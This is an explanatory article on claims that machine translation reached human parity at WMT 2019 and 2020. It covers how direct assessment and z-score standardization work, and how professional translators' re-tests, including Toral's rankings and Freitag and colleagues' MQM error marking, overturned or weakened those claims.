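# Human-parity claims in machine translation at WMT 2019 and 2020, and their re-evaluation by professional translators

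## What human parity in translation means and how WMT measured it

A machine translation system reaches human parity, roughly speaking, when people judge its translations to be as good as a human translator's. Several of the best-known claims of parity come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition where many systems translate the same new texts and are ranked by human judgement. In 2019 WMT's organisers reported parity from German to English and from English to Russian, and a system that surpassed the human translation from English to German. Antonio Toral, of the University of Groningen, re-tested those claims in 2020. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark every error in top translations from WMT 2020, which used different texts from 2019, and every human translation ranked above every machine's. Much of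 the dispute is about how to judge a translation, and it began before 2019.

WMT started as a workshop in 2006 and later became a conference. The organisers publish the test texts, translations and ratings, so outsiders can check the results. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams could enter for any of 18 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 there were 30 pairs and professional annotators did the rating. For the established pairs in 2019, the organisers took about 2,000 sentences in each language from online news and paid for human translations. A human translation used as a standard for scoring or as an entry in the ranking is called a reference translation. The translators' brief was to stay as literal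 as fluent language allows and to keep the original's division into sentences.

Translations are hard to score because a sentence can have more than one correct translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) includes two professional translations of a Chinese sentence about meetings between Apple and the retailer Suning. One has "the upper management of Suning and Apple has met frequently in recent times", and the other has "Suning executives met frequently with Apple". The wording differs almost throughout. The second version is smoother but omits that the meetings were recent, and an evaluator has to decide how much that matters.

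An automatic metric, a program that scores translations without a human rater, cannot easily show whether a machine has reached human parity. The most common one, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Toral (2020) used BLEU in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* to compare three English versions of the German test text from WMT 2019. With one human translation as the reference, the best machine translation scored 35.9 and a second human translation scored only 21.9. The lower score may mean only that the two translators chose different words, not that the second was far worse than the machine.

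### Parity as a statistical result

The definition that Toral and others use comes from a team at Microsoft, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. People score a machine's translations of a test text and a human's translations of the same text. If the two sets of scores do not differ significantly, the machine has reached human parity on that test. Toral defines super-human performance to match: the machine's scores are significantly higher. (By the usual convention a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.)

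Parity in this sense means that a test found no difference between human and machine translation, which is weaker than evidence that they are equal. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated that ratings of 1,500 segments (the units people rate, usually sentences) give a better than 80% chance of detecting even a narrow gap between two systems. With a few dozen ratings, a tie between human and machine may mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference.

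The result also depends on which human translation the machine is compared with. Microsoft's raters scored the company's best system and three human-made English versions of the same Chinese text on a scale of 0 to 100. The system averaged 69.0 and a translation Microsoft had newly commissioned averaged 68.5, a statistical tie. WMT's own reference translation averaged 62.1, significantly below the system. The third version, which people had made by correcting the output of Google Translate, averaged 67.3, also significantly below the system. The same system was therefore at parity with one human translation and super-human against another. Hassan and colleagues acknowledged this and limited their claim to one test set and one set of human translations, without extending it to other languages or subjects.

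The result also depends on the text and the rater. A good translator has little room to do better than a machine on an easy text, and a rater who overlooks an error cannot lower the score for it.

### Direct assessment, step by step

Since 2017, WMT had based its official rankings on direct assessment. A rater sees one translation at a time and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how adequately it expresses the meaning of the original. The rater does not know which system or person produced it.

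In source-based rating, raters compare the translation with the original text, so they must read both languages. In reference-based rating, they compare it with a human translation, called the reference, and need only the target language. WMT 2019 used source-based rating for translation out of English and reference-based rating for translation into English, because the organisers had few native English speakers who were fluent in the other languages. Since source-based raters don't compare translations with the reference, it can be ranked as if it were another system.

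For German to English, raters judged translations against the reference translation, so a second human translation, the one with the low overlap of 21.9, represented human performance in the ranking. If raters favour wording that resembles the reference, they would have marked this translation down for differing from it, which would have improved the machine's relative standing. Toral calls this reference bias and cites studies that found it and one that did not.

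Many of the ratings came from crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks and usually without training in translation. To catch careless workers, the organisers hid damaged translations among the real ones. A program made these by replacing a phrase in a genuine translation with one of the same length from elsewhere in the test set's reference translations. In a translation of nine to fifteen words, it replaced four. The organisers excluded workers who did not score the damaged versions significantly lower than the intact ones. Barrault and colleagues report that 766 of 1,706 workers (45%) passed, with rates ranging from 20% for Gujarati to English to 71% for German to English. The check is good at filtering out people who click at random, but it is a poor test of whether someone can tell a good translation from a nearly good one, since anyone who reads a twelve-word sentence will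 probably notice four stray words in it.

Raters also use the scale differently, some generously and some not. WMT therefore converts each rating into a standardized score, or z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores spread around their mean. In an invented example, a lenient rater with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5 gives translation Y a 92, so z = (92 − 90)/5 = 0.4. A strict rater with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 gives translation X an 80, so z = (80 − 70)/10 = 1.0. Y has the higher raw score, but X has the higher standardized score because 80 is well above the strict rater's usual score, while 92 is close to the lenient rater's.

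The correction assumes that raters saw a similar mix of good and bad translations. If a rater happens to receive mostly bad ones, their mean score will be low even if they are not strict, and a middling translation will get too high a z-score. In its standard tasks, WMT guarded against this by putting an equal share of every system's output into each batch of 100. The tasks behind the 2019 parity claims kept documents together and drew them at random, so the mix each rater saw depended more on chance.

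Finally, the organisers average the standardised scores for each segment, and then over all of a system's segments. They compare every pair of systems with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one system's scores tend to rank above the other's more than chance would explain. They then group the systems into clusters, so that every system in a cluster is significantly better than every system in the clusters below it. Systems within a cluster count as tied, whatever their order. A machine system in the same cluster as the human translation is at parity, and one in a higher cluster is super-human.

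### Microsoft's claim of 2018 and the replies

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft used this method when they announced parity for Chinese-English news translation in March 2018. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of the WMT 2017 test set against the source text. Two groups soon re-tested the claim on the released translations and between them raised three objections: the raters had seen isolated sentences, the raters were not translators, and half of the "Chinese" source text had itself been translated from English.

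Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how judging sentences in isolation affected the result. They showed professional translators the human and machine versions side by side and asked which better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On single sentences in random order, the translators chose the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, which is not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose the machine in 37% of cases and the human in 52%, a significant difference. Some errors appear only across sentences. In one six-sentence article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three names that might each pass on their own, including one that began with "Twitter".

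These raters were professionals in both conditions, and on single sentences they still could not distinguish human from machine translation, so using professional raters was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also showed raters the neighbouring source sentences. Two professional translators then ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's system, while three bilingual researchers showed a smaller gap that was not significant. The translators also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did. The study had only five raters, but the difference between the groups is consistent with earlier work in which crowd workers were more lenient towards machine output than translators were.

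WMT used to build its test sets by translating news in both directions and pooling the two halves, so half of the Chinese text that Microsoft's system translated had itself been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, and specialists call these traits translationese. Toral and colleagues' main result was that the human translation ranked significantly higher on text originally written in Chinese, while the machine ranked slightly, but not significantly, higher on text originally written in English.

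That pattern does not come from their choice of raters or method, because it is also there in Microsoft's own crowd ratings. Graham and colleagues split those ratings by the original language of the text:

| Original language of the text | Distinct sentences | Human translation, average score | Microsoft's best system, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
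| Both together | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The overall tie averaged a human lead on text originally written in Chinese and a machine lead on text translated into Chinese. The same authors checked the systems entered at WMT in 2017 and 2018 and found that nearly all scored higher on the translated half. The average advantage ranged from 1.65 points for Russian-to-English to 18.04 for English-to-Latvian. The results of comparisons between two machines mostly stayed the same, since both gained by similar amounts. Translated source text is more likely to distort a comparison with a human. In Microsoft's data, Toral and colleagues found that it raised the machine's score a good deal and the human's hardly at all.

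Graham and colleagues criticized both Microsoft's evidence and the two re-tests. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but these were repeated ratings of the 181 sentences in the table, which is weak evidence for a tie. They objected that each re-test relied on a handful of raters who often disagreed, and that both ranked translations side by side, a method WMT had abandoned. They also considered the 55 documents sampled by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk too few. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a small sample mainly produces false ties and the re-test found a difference on whole documents. It does make the tie on single sentences less secure.

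### What WMT changed for 2019

In their 2020 article Läubli and colleagues, by then a team that included authors of both re-tests, turned the criticisms into five recommendations:

- use professional translators as raters
- evaluate documents and not single sentences
- rate the fluency of the translation as well as its accuracy
- do not edit reference translations heavily for fluency
- use source texts that are not themselves translations

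The advice on editing came from a new experiment. The team bought a second human translation of the Chinese articles, which the vendor had polished into natural English at the cost of some content. Because this translation was less accurate, the machine was again at parity with it. Raters who judged accuracy on whole documents preferred the human version by only 50% to 41%, which was no longer a significant margin.

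WMT 2019 fully fixed the problem with the source text. For every language pair in which anyone later claimed parity, the test set contained only text originally written in the source language.

One WMT result suggests how much test conditions can matter. In 2018, a system from Charles University in Prague significantly outscored the human translation from English to Czech. The same system entered again in 2019 and lost clearly, averaging a standardized score of 0.401 against the human's 0.642. It also lost when raters saw isolated segments, as they had in 2018, so added context cannot fully explain the change. Barrault and colleagues could not say whether weaker reference translations in 2018, different documents or the style of rating had produced the earlier win. Translated source text is another possible cause, since it had raised the average system's score from English to Czech by almost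 13 points.

WMT partly fixed the lack of context. For some language pairs, including all three with parity claims, raters now saw a document's segments in their original order, but still one at a time. Toral points out that a rater may have forgotten a relevant detail from earlier in a long article and cannot look ahead, which matters most for a headline whose meaning only becomes clear from the story. Raters also gave each document an overall score, but there were too few of these scores to support a parity claim, and the organisers did not base one on them.

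WMT continued to use the same kinds of raters. Crowd workers and machine-translation researchers supplied the judgements, in roughly equal numbers after the organisers removed the crowd workers who failed the screening. WMT did not recruit professional translators to check whether they would agree.

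## Overall ratings of the WMT 2019 translations

WMT 2019 ranked a human translation alongside the machine translations in nine language directions, and the human translation scored higher than every machine translation in six of them. The parity claims concern the other three, where the top machine was Facebook-FAIR, from Facebook's AI research laboratory. Barrault and colleagues reported that Facebook-FAIR was super-human from English to German and tied with the human translation from English to Russian. They also reported that many systems tied with the human translation from German to English. The table compares the human translation with the machine that had the highest standardized score, which determines the official ranking.

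| Direction | Human, raw average | Human, standardized | Best machine, raw average | Best machine, standardized | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 90.3 | 0.240 | 90.3 | 0.347 | machine ahead |
| English to Russian | 89.5 | 0.536 | 88.5 | 0.506 | tie |
| German to English | 79.0 | 0.027 | 81.6 | 0.146 | tie |
| English to Chinese | 82.5 | 0.368 | 83.0 | 0.306 | human ahead |
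| English to Gujarati | 73.1 | 0.701 | 72.2 | 0.663 | human ahead |
| English to Czech | 91.2 | 0.642 | 86.0 | 0.402 | human ahead |
| English to Finnish | 94.8 | 1.007 | 82.6 | 0.586 | human ahead |
| English to Kazakh | 81.5 | 0.746 | 67.6 | 0.262 | human ahead |
| English to Lithuanian | 90.5 | 1.017 | 72.8 | 0.388 | human ahead |

Raters saw each article's segments in their original order but one at a time. For English to German, the organisers collected about 2,150 ratings per system, more than the 1,500 that Graham, Haddow and Koehn had recommended for detecting a small difference.

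The published totals also show that researchers supplied all the official ratings of English-to-German and English-to-Russian translations, while crowd workers supplied those of German-to-English translations. WMT asked each competing team for eight hours of rating. The researchers rated blind, but WMT no longer required them to score the damaged translations with which it screened crowd workers.

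### Why the English-German result was fragile

From English to German, Facebook-FAIR and the human translator both had a raw average of 90.3, below two Microsoft systems with 93.0 and 92.6. Facebook-FAIR came first only on standardized scores, with 0.347. The Microsoft systems scored 0.311 and 0.296, and the human translator scored 0.240.

The raw averages were equal, so the human's lower standardized score must come from differences between the raters. On the whole, the human's segments went to raters whose scores had a higher average or a wider spread. Standardizing was the right correction if those raters were lenient, but it lowered the human's score unfairly if they had simply received better translations to rate. The averages alone are not enough to determine which happened.

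The mix of systems a rater happened to see could affect the standardized scores. WMT filled each batch with whole articles, about 70 segments in all, drawn at random from 23 entries, one of which averaged only 43.3. If a rater gives 60 segments a score of 90 and ten segments from that poor system a 43, the rater's mean is 83.3 and the standard deviation is 16.4, so each 90 becomes (90 − 83.3)/16.4 = 0.41. For a rater whose mean is 90, the same score becomes 0. That difference is nearly four times Facebook-FAIR's lead over the human. Such differences partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, so the example does not prove that the lead was due to chance. But *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* later found, in simulations based on real data, that a very good or very bad system can change how the other systems rank and cluster.

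One way to distinguish a strict rater from one who was given worse translations is to have several people score the same segments. WMT collected such ratings in 2022, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses them to compare ways of standardizing scores. In 2019 there was no agreed method. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), for example, reports raw averages for new ratings of the same English-German texts, collected with WMT's own rating template.

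Junczys-Dowmunt (2019), in *Microsoft Translator at WMT 2019*, questioned the ranking as soon as the preliminary scores came out. Microsoft used raw scores to decide which systems to deploy because it had found standardized scores unreliable. In its experience, a rise of three points usually meant a drastically better system, especially above 90. Microsoft had an interest in favouring raw scores, since its own systems led on them. Raw scores are also flawed, because a system's score can be higher simply because its raters were generous. Standardizing did not always favour machines. From English to Chinese, two systems had higher raw averages than the human translation (83.3 and 83.0 against 82.5), but the human translation still came first on standardized scores.

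Facebook-FAIR did better on the whole-document scores, where its system led the human on both measures, with a raw average of 82.6 against 81.0 and a standardized score of 0.530 against 0.335. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019) cite this in *Facebook FAIR’s WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* as further evidence that their system outperformed human translation. The result is a little surprising because the system translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. It generated 50 candidate translations and chose among them by combining three probabilities: the candidate given the source, the source given the candidate, and the candidate as German text. However, the article scores came from the same people in the same sitting as the segment scores, so they are not independent confirmation.

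Barrault and colleagues warned that "the indications of human parity should not be overvalued" and gave the English-German discrepancy as their example, noting that without standardization Facebook-FAIR was only level with the human translation. Facebook AI (2019) was less careful in its announcement, published on the first day of the conference. It described the translations as "declared superhuman by the WMT organizers" and explained this to mean that evaluators preferred them to the work of human experts. It mentioned neither the equal raw averages nor the warning. "Preferred" is also imprecise, since raters saw one translation at a time and never chose between the two.

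### Rating each segment at least fifteen times

An average over a test set can hide a few terrible translations. In *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (2020), Graham, Federmann and colleagues looked for them in the three directions with parity claims. Three of the paper's four authors also co-wrote the WMT findings, so it was more a defence of the result than an outside check.

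Graham and colleagues drew 540 segments at random for each translation direction and collected at least 15 ratings each for the human translation and Facebook-FAIR's translation of every segment. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the source text and scored it from 0 to 100. Averaging many ratings of one segment makes its score far more reliable than the one or two ratings it might get in the main competition. Graham and colleagues then counted the segments on which one translation averaged below 50 and the other above 50.

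| Direction | Machine below 50, human above | Human below 50, machine above |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 12 | 0 |
| English to German | 2 | 3 |
| German to English | 7 | 6 |

From English to Russian, the machine and the human translator tied in the official evaluation, but the machine made a few serious errors that the human avoided. In one, it translated "detained" migrant children as "delayed". Between English and German, serious errors were rare and about equally divided between the machine and the human, and slightly more of the machine's translations scored near the top of the scale. From English to German, the machine translated "trough" in a weather report with the German word for an animal's feeding trough, and the human translator put one headline announcement in the wrong tense.

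Graham and colleagues describe German to English as a second super-human result, although the official list has it as a tie. Facebook-FAIR and the human were in the same cluster, but in a direct comparison the machine scored significantly higher, by 0.12. They shared a cluster because several systems ranked between them, with gaps too small to be significant. The official results therefore favoured the machine more than a tie implies.

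The segment study supports the claim that Facebook-FAIR rarely produced a very bad translation, but it is much weaker evidence of parity. Raters saw each segment without the rest of the article, which was one of the main complaints about the 2018 parity claim. A cut-off at 50 also detects only gross failures, and a professional translator's advantage might lie mostly in smaller differences in quality.

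Some of the scores are hard to believe as well. One German sentence was about Elon Musk's announcement that he wanted to take Tesla private. The human translation used the phrase "to take Tesla off the stock exchange" and averaged 7.3 out of 100. The machine translation used "stock market" instead of "stock exchange" and averaged 96.0. Graham and colleagues suggest that companies leave stock markets, not stock exchanges, but a reader would learn the same thing from either version. When at least 15 people give an accurate translation an average score of 7, the ratings are more likely to be at fault than the translation. Crowd workers have also misjudged translations on a larger scale. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), a small study of WMT 2022 translations, they rated the human translation lowest whether they read the translations or listened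 to them.

Graham and colleagues also renewed the criticism of the re-tests of Microsoft's 2018 claim, citing non-standard significance tests and unplanned sample sizes, among other problems. They did not discuss Toral's re-test of the 2019 claims, which appeared the same year, but parts of their criticism apply to it.

### Toral's re-test

Toral used the first twenty articles of each test set, a total of 317 sentences from German to English and 302 in each of the other two directions. Fourteen people compared Facebook-FAIR's translations with human ones. Eight were translators, and the other six were native speakers of the target language who had an advanced command of the source language but no background in translation.

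The evaluators saw the competing translations side by side, in random order, and ranked them, with ties allowed. They could also see the source sentences just before and after the current one, and had the full source article in a separate file. Toral asked them to finish each article in one session. In every translation direction, they judged the translations against the source text rather than a human reference translation.

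To test for significance, Toral set the ties aside and counted how often the evaluators chose the human translation in the remaining comparisons. If they had no real preference, the split should be close to half and half, and a sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The results from English were:

| Direction and evaluators | Preferred human | Preferred machine | p-value |
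|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2 translators | 36.9% | 34.9% | 0.6 |
| English to German, 3 non-translators | 36.7% | 42.3% | 0.06 |
| English to Russian, 4 translators | 42.3% | 34.4% | below 0.01 |
| English to Russian, 2 non-translators | 45.5% | 35.8% | below 0.01 |

For English to Russian, both groups rated the human translation higher, and Toral rejected the claim of parity. This is the most convincing of the three reversals because other evidence also favors the human translation. It scored slightly higher in WMT's own ratings, and the machine made all twelve lopsided failures in the segment study. The translators' training cannot explain the change from WMT's tie, since the non-translators preferred the human translation by an even larger margin. The extra context may have contributed to the change, and so may the side-by-side display, which makes small differences easier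 to notice.

From English to German, neither group had a significant preference. Toral concluded that the super-human claim was refuted and that parity remained. "Refuted" is too strong, because the re-test was much smaller than WMT's and the non-translators came close to a significant preference for the machine. Still, the machine's advantage did not reappear, and the translators' ratings showed no sign of it. Together with the equal raw averages, that is a good reason not to believe the super-human claim.

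The finding of parity is just as tentative. The two translators made 432 choices that were not ties, and they split 51 to 49, when a sign test on that number requires a split of about 55 to 45 for significance. The overall split also averages two translators who disagreed. One chose the human translation in 54.7% of the untied cases and the other chose the machine translation in 51.5%, so a third translator could have changed the result.

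### Two human translations and reference bias

Toral had two translators and one non-translator judge three German-to-English translations against the source text: the machine translation, WMT's reference translation and the second human translation, which had competed with the machines. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of cases in which the evaluator preferred the first-named translation, followed by the percentage for the second.

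| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing human, machine | 46, 34 | 57, 35 | 19, 66 |
| Reference, machine | 39, 40 | 42, 46 | 22, 59 |
| Competing human, reference | 49, 35 | 56, 37 | 30, 40 |

Together, the translators significantly preferred the competing human translation to both the machine translation and the reference (p < 0.001 for each). They had no significant preference between the reference and the machine translation (p = 0.4). The claim of parity therefore held only against the worse of the two human translations, although WMT had compared the machine with the better one and rated the machine higher.

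Toral attributes this at least partly to reference bias, the tendency of raters to favour wording that resembles the reference. The crowd workers judged against the weaker of the two human translations. The better one shared far fewer word sequences with that reference than the machine translation did (BLEU scores of 21.9 and 35.9), and it was not much closer to the machine translation (26.5).

Reference bias fits the facts, but the crowd workers' own tastes could also explain the WMT ratings. The non-translator did not use any translation as a standard and still preferred the machine to the competing human translation by 66% to 19%, a wider margin than in any other comparison. If many of WMT's crowd workers had similar tastes, they might have favoured the machine even without a reference. One person's choices don't show how common those tastes are, and both taste and reference bias could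 have affected the ratings. To separate the two, the same raters would need to score the same translations with and without the reference.

### What fourteen evaluators can establish

Toral acknowledges that the small numbers of sentences and evaluators limit the conclusions. The p-values probably also overstate the strength of the evidence. The sign test treats every choice as independent, but the 905 untied choices by translators from English to Russian came from four people judging the same 302 sentences. Only one of those translators had a significant preference when analysed individually. Graham, Haddow and Koehn had made a similar objection to Microsoft's repeated ratings in 2018.

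The evaluators did not agree closely either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.239 to 0.326 among translators. From English to German, translators agreed more than non-translators (0.326 against 0.266), but from English to Russian the two groups barely differed. The contrast was largest from German to English, where the two translators had a kappa of 0.320 with each other but only 0.107 and 0.125 with the non-translator. Toral takes this as support for using professionals, although the comparison again depends heavily on one non-translator.

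The re-test changed the evaluators, the context and the method of comparison together, so it also cannot show how much each mattered. Evaluators' answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggest that the full article mattered less than one might expect. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), translators rated their use of it at 1.4 on average and non-translators at 2. They consulted the neighbouring sentences more often, at 2.9 and 3.5 respectively. Three of the eight people who opened the full article used it mainly for sentences near the beginning, such as headlines.

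Toral also suggests that parity may have held from English to German because the human translation was "not as good as it could be". The re-test had no second human translation into German to compare it with. In the questionnaire, three of the eight translators across all directions said that the translations they saw were similar in quality and not very good, and one of the eight believed they were all machine translations. WMT's instruction to translate literally may have lowered the quality of the human translation. In the segment study, three of the human's German translations scored below 50, and one of them translated "broadcast networks" and "full Senate" too literally.

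## Error counts by professional translators on the WMT 2020 translations

WMT's own results for 2020 were less favourable to machines than those of 2019. Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues (2020), in *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)*, ranked human translations alongside machine translations in 15 language directions:

| Official result | Directions |
|---|---|
| Human significantly above every machine | English to Chinese, Czech, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Tamil |
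| One human translation above every machine, two others not | English to German |
| Human tied with at least one top machine | German to English, Russian to English, English to Inuktitut |
| One machine significantly above the human | Chinese to English |
| Human average below those of three or four machines | English to Khmer, English to Pashto, German to French, French to German |

The Khmer, Pashto and French-German results are weak evidence, because raters saw isolated segments and some of the source text was itself a translation.

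From English to German, one human translation was alone in the top cluster, a second tied with four machines, and a third was in a lower cluster. The organisers concluded that a machine that ties with one translator does not necessarily tie with human translators in general, and that the variation "demands modesty before making any claims about human parity". They also noted that machines had not repeated their 2018 and 2019 wins over human translations from English to Czech and to German.

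In Barrault and colleagues' significance tests for Chinese to English, ByteDance's system, VolcTrans, was alone in the top cluster, and nine machines scored significantly higher than the human translation in direct comparisons. VolcTrans was super-human by the definition behind the 2019 English-German claim. Barrault and colleagues nevertheless describe Chinese to English as a direction where some machines tied with the human translation.

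Researchers from the competing teams and translators hired by WMT rated the English to German translations. The hired translators supplied about a third of all ratings out of English. The raters compared each translation with the source text, saw the whole document on one screen and could go back to change a score, which the 2019 interface had not allowed. For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared translations with a human reference translation, still one segment at a time. Of the 878 crowd workers who took part, 178 (20%) passed the screening.

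### How the error counts worked

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated translations of 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, of which three were human for German and two for English. The rest came from machines, including all the top systems in WMT's ranking and others that added variety.

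Six professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment. Each translator who received a document marked all ten translations of it, in random order and without knowing where they came from. A strict rater therefore lowered every system's score on that document. WMT's raters scored different systems on different documents, and Knowles examined how differences in document difficulty may affect the rankings. WMT also had far fewer usable ratings per segment, with an average of 0.47 for English to German and 0.86 for Chinese to English.

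The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a framework that came out of two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Instead of giving an overall score, a rater highlights each error in the text and assigns it a category and a severity. The main categories are:

- accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text
- fluency, which covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and register
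- terminology
- style
- local conventions, such as the format of names and dates

Raters read each document in order. They were to accept wording that looked doubtful alone but worked in context, and to mark wording that looked fine alone but was wrong in context. Each error then costs a fixed number of points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: may confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor: noticeable, but without loss of meaning | 1 |
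| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of the rater's taste | 0 |
| Non-translation: a segment too garbled to separate its errors | 25 |

Suppose an article says a company cut 40 jobs, but the translation says it created them. One rater marks this as a major mistranslation (5 points), a wrong adjective ending as a minor grammar error (1 point), and the wrong style of quotation mark as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. If the other two raters' totals are 5.0 and 6.0, the segment's final score is the average of the three, 5.7. A system's score is the average over all its segments, and lower is better.

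Raters marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe, so no segment could score worse than 25. This limit leaves out errors only in very bad segments, which were more common in machine output, so it probably made the machine translations look slightly better than they were.

For comparison, Freitag and colleagues collected ratings on a simpler scale, the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM). Raters see the source and translation of a whole document and give each segment a single score from 0 to 6. In their preprint, they defined 6 as perfect meaning and grammar, 4 as most of the meaning preserved with a few grammar mistakes, and 0 as nonsense. Crowd workers gave one set of SQM ratings, and a separate group of six professionals per language pair gave another.

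### What changed in the rankings

The table gives each translation's WMT rank among those in the study, followed by its average scores from the new ratings. It includes all the human translations and some of the machine translations.

| Direction | Translation | WMT rank | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Human-B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
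| English to German | Human-A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| English to German | Human-P | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| English to German | Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| English to German | OPPO | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Chinese to English | Human-A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Chinese to English | Human-B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Chinese to English | VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
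| Chinese to English | THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

Every human translation ranked statistically significantly above every machine system on MQM. The extent to which this reverses the original WMT ranking depends on the language direction.

For English to German, WMT had already ranked Human-B significantly above every machine, and it ranked above them on MQM too. Human-A went from a tie with four machines at WMT to a clear lead on MQM. Only Human-P's result reversed, from significantly below four of the seven machines at WMT to above all seven on MQM.

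For Chinese to English, Human-B was the only human translation rated at WMT. It had scored significantly below all eight machine systems in the study there, but it beat all eight on MQM. Human-A had no WMT rank to compare because it had served as the reference translation.

The ranking of the machine systems also changed, though less. The European Commission's eTranslation rose from last to third among the seven systems translating into German, while VolcTrans remained the best machine system translating from Chinese.

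These results show that ratings collected with WMT's method can fail to show an advantage that professional translators find in human translations, or can even score human translations below machine translations. They do not directly overturn the 2019 claims, which concerned other texts and a system, Facebook-FAIR's, that was not in this study.

Dividing the points for major errors by five gives a rough count of those errors, and so a sense of how large the human lead was. From English to German, Human-B had about one major error in 23 segments and the best machine had one in five. From Chinese to English, Human-A had about 0.54 per segment and VolcTrans had 0.85, so even the better human translation from Chinese was not of a high standard. Freitag and colleagues suspected at first that people had produced it by correcting machine output, but found that professionals had translated it without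 machine translation. They suggest that the formal style of Chinese government news pages, the source of most of the sentences, may be hard to put into English.

### Expertise and error marking

The study changed both the raters and the method. The SQM ratings help separate the effects of these changes, because crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and had the same access to the source and the document. A difference between their scores should therefore mostly reflect who was rating.

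For English to German, crowd workers scored Human-A only 0.09 points above the best machine, while professionals scored it 0.95 points above. The crowd workers ranked Human-B first and Human-A second, but they scored almost everything near 5. For Chinese to English, they ranked a machine, THUNLP, first and gave Human-B the same score as VolcTrans, while the professionals ranked both human translations above all the machines. In 2018, Toral and colleagues had also found a wider gap between human and machine translations when professionals did the rating, though with far fewer ratings.

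Professional raters therefore ranked the human translations above the machine translations even without marking errors. Freitag and colleagues write that the gap between human and machine is even more visible on MQM, but MQM and SQM have scales of different lengths, so the raw gaps are not comparable. One way to compare them is to divide the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine translation by the full spread of scores. By this measure, marking errors widened the gap a little for English to German, from 20% on professional SQM to 27% on MQM, but not for Chinese to English, where it was 58% on both.

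MQM's clearer benefits are consistency and detail. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English on MQM, against 0.304 and 0.169 on professional SQM. Freitag and colleagues sorted MQM scores into seven bins for this comparison. Most German scores probably fell into the lowest two, which may have made agreement easier. MQM cost about three times as much as SQM, and professional SQM ratings cost about the same as crowd ratings. Freitag and colleagues considered professional SQM good enough for a competition like WMT and recommended MQM for systems that are close in quality.

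### Why the WMT ratings differed

Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. They point to the rankings of Human-P, a version of Human-A that linguists reworded as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. WMT's raters ranked it last of the ten translations, while both groups of professionals ranked it third.

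This fits a preference for literal wording, but not one specific to crowd workers. The WMT raters who put Human-P last were researchers and translators, although the study's abstract refers to "WMT crowd workers". The crowd workers, who rated it on SQM, placed it fifth. Human-P also had about twice as many major errors as Human-A, so the rewording introduced errors too. Some raters may have marked it down for those errors, but that would not explain why they preferred machine translations with even more.

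For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers judged Human-B against Human-A, so reference bias is another possible cause, as Toral had suggested for German to English in 2019. The crowd SQM ratings are a partial check because those workers judged against the Chinese source. They still ranked Human-B seventh of ten, though within 0.08 points of first place. The reference may therefore explain Human-B's poor result at WMT, but crowd workers still did not detect the human lead without it.

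In the professionals' error marks, mistranslated words and phrases accounted for 63% of the difference between the average machine and average human scores from English to German, and for 85% from Chinese to English. The human average for German excludes the paraphrase. The other raters probably overlooked these mistranslations, since a wrong meaning in a fluent sentence is easy to miss for someone who reads quickly or knows the source language less well.

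In both directions, the human translators lost more points than the machines for adding material, and when translating from Chinese they also lost more for omissions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes add words for fluency or clarity that are accurate in context but absent from the aligned source sentence. If so, the method slightly overstates human error.

### How well the result holds up

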